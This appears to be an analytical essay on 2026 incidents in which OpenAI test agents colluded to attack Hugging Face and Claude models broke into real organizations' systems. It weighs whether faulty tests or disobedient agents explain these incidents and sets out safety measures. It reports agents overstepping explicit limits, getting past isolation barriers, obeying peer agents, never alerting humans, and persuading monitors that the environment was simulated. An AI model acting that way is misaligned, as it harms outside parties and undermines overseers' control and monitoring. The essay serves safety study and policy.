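OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that lasted several days. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had proposed monitoring users for signs of bioterrorism.

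Most of the agents could already produce the correct string by cheating. Their written reasoning shows they expected an automated scorer to reject strings obtained that way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how the string was obtained, so the attack didn't help them.

The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, and some declined to take part. One that continued wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

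OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. The company later found a fourth incident, from January. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

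### Faulty tests or disobedient agents

One explanation is that the incidents resulted from the test setup, because the companies had asked the models to hack and had switched off the filters that customers face. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that OpenAI's first account described models with reduced refusals. Anthropic's prompts placed no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden string, and the company at first considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things."

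OpenAI's technical report partly supports this explanation. It describes the attack as an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the software and standing instructions used in OpenAI's products. If faulty tests are the main explanation, the misuse-only model may still be a fair approximation for products, and the remedy is to isolate tests properly and keep safeguards on wherever possible. But a company that runs many agents can't ignore the remaining risk. If one in 50 agents would attack an outside system, a hundredfold reduction would still leave ten attackers among 50,000.

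The other explanation is that the agents exceeded their instructions. A missing refusal lets a model do harm when somebody asks for it, but nobody asked for an attack on Hugging Face. According to Wijk and colleagues, the two models also weren't versions trained without refusals. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating, which became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. If this explanation is right, companies have to change how they train models and prepare for disobedience even in a well-built test. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

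Anthropic has since changed its interpretation. In September it reported restarting Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed the model's behavior, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The company also admitted relying too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

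The faulty-test explanation fits Claude Opus 4.7's behavior better. The model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and it became much less likely to proceed when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorized. But an accidental connection can't explain a separate British test, in which the testers gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose and it still took unauthorized actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

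The OpenAI attack is the clearest evidence against the misuse-only model, because the instructions ruled out what the agents did. None of the incidents shows the kind of long-term plan that people worried about AI takeover describe. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks. Some of OpenAI's agents did drift from their assigned tasks, giving up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Even so, someone can accept that agents disobey and expect the damage to stay far below a catastrophe.

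The explanation a funder accepts can change what it should buy. Suppose a funder put p at 80 percent before July, or odds of four to one. If such incidents are three times as likely in a world where misalignment could cause a catastrophe, the odds fall to four to three and p to 57 percent. In the first example, weight security then becomes a better purchase than vetting. If faulty tests would have produced the incidents almost as often in either world, with a ratio of, say, 1.2 instead of three, p falls only to 77 percent and vetting remains the better purchase.

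### Measures that help in both cases

Some measures are worth having under either explanation, because they block a harmful action whether a person or an AI started it.

| Measure | Against a person | Against an AI that disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Keeps thieves from copying the model | Keeps the model from copying itself to outside computers |
| Capability evaluations | Show which models attackers would find useful | Show which models could do serious damage by themselves |
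| Monitoring of use | Flags a user's harmful project | Flags the same actions when no user requested them |
| Incident reporting | Warns others about an attacker's methods | Prompts other developers to check their own models |
| Isolated test systems | Keep intruders away from models without filters | Keep those models away from real systems |
| Outside audits | Check the filters and the conduct of a company's leaders | Check a company's account of how its models behave |
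| Patched software | Closes flaws to hackers | Closes the same flaws to agents |
| Pandemic defense | Slows an outbreak that a terrorist started | Slows an outbreak that an AI caused |

Most of these measures need some changes to work against an AI. RAND's higher security levels already guard against insiders, and an AI agent resembles an insider who works around the clock. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave works equally well against human insiders and AI agents. Approval rules are weaker if an agent can control the computers that enforce them. On July 19, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, and OpenAI later quarantined the main model's weights. Anthropic says Claude never tried to copy itself out in the three incidents the company first reported.

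Capability evaluations have to cover what a model chooses to do as well as what it can do. Anthropic's tests before release hadn't warned it of such serious misbehavior. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real, but it has now added one. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so those figures may not carry over to real systems.

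A company worried only about misuse would monitor only its customers. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on the July tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires this monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes.

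Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough, however. Anthropic found that one set of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated claims that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. Anthropic's monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. This research also helps against misuse, because a criminal can make the same claim to a monitor.

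Incident reports are useful even before anyone knows who is responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents had carried it out, and OpenAI made the connection four days later. Anthropic began its own search two days after OpenAI went public. The two victims it had contacted by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Companies also need to share reports internally. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't realize what it meant.

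Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended, which makes proper isolation one of the cheapest remedies. OpenAI's tests did have barriers, but the agents got past them, so OpenAI now wants several independent barriers. Isolation would be worthwhile even if AI always obeyed, because an intruder or disloyal employee who reached a test system might find the strongest model running without filters.

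Outside audits can contradict a company. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. But a voluntary audit depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI set the period, agreed on the questions that Wijk and colleagues could examine during their six days on site, and could remove unpublished information from their report. The investigators acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders again affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. A legal duty to admit auditors would reduce that pressure.

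According to The Decoder, METR also wants investigators to search a model's training data and retrain models without parts of it, to see which parts cause the bad behavior. The same access would help auditors find a loyalty an executive planted.

Ordinary computer security would have stopped some of these attacks. Claude got in through weak passwords and unprotected entry points, which criminals also use. OpenAI's agents also exploited previously unknown flaws that had no patch. Defenders can prepare for disobedient AI and human attackers together, since OpenAI expects human attackers to deploy similar groups of agents.

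Respirators and clean air work the same way whether a person or an AI released the pathogen. A DNA supplier that verifies its customers would also turn away an AI agent with no institution behind it. But pandemic defense does nothing against an AI that causes a catastrophe without a pathogen, so it is probably worth less against misalignment than against misuse. If it is worth 10 in the misuse case and 3 in the misalignment case, it is worth more than weight security when p is above 43 percent.

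### Measures that conflict

Justifying a measure that does harm in one case takes a much higher p. If a measure is worth 10 when misuse is the sole danger and −20 otherwise, p must be above 67 percent for it to be better than doing nothing, and above 87 percent for it to be better than weight security. A measure can also be worth more when misuse is not the sole danger, as obedience is.

**Training for maximum obedience** reduces the risk from an AI that ignores its instructions but increases the risk from a person who gives it harmful ones. Agents can also be too ready to obey one another, as they were in the Hugging Face attack. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code, then went ahead after another agent posted its approval. OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorized instructions. Some agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical, and training only for obedience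 might remove that reluctance.

A developer can get much of the benefit of both refusal and human control by training a model to decline some orders but never to resist being stopped or corrected. Refusals hinder a criminal, or a president who gives an illegal order, and accepting shutdown limits the damage if the model's own judgment is wrong.

**Concentrating access** keeps a model from terrorists and leaves fewer copies to shut down if it misbehaves. But it also means fewer independent models can check it. Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though it was one of the two models in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. A strong model from another developer would have been a useful second reader. Concentrating access can also hinder defenders. Commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigation, though OpenAI has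 since brought the company into its trusted-access program.

**Long internal use** of a model gives society time to prepare for misuse, but outsiders meanwhile cannot see how the model behaves. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the July attack. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe, but it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

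In the earlier invented example, keeping a model closed for half a year prevented 0.084 attacks. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that AI does not obey. The extra internal use then cancels that benefit if, when AI does not obey, it has a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as one attack. This assumes that releasing the model would remove the internal danger, which favors release. A company can reduce the conflict between preventing misuse and limiting internal danger by using its public safeguards internally and letting outside evaluators and a varied group of early users work with the model.

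**Publishing weights** gives attackers a model without working safeguards, but it also lets independent scientists look for hidden behavior. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model involved in the July attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. If misalignment is a danger, publication can also increase it, because nobody can shut down every copy of a model that turns out to misbehave. A developer can instead let vetted researchers experiment with the model on the developer's computers, or publish the evidence without the weights, as Anthropic did with the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident.
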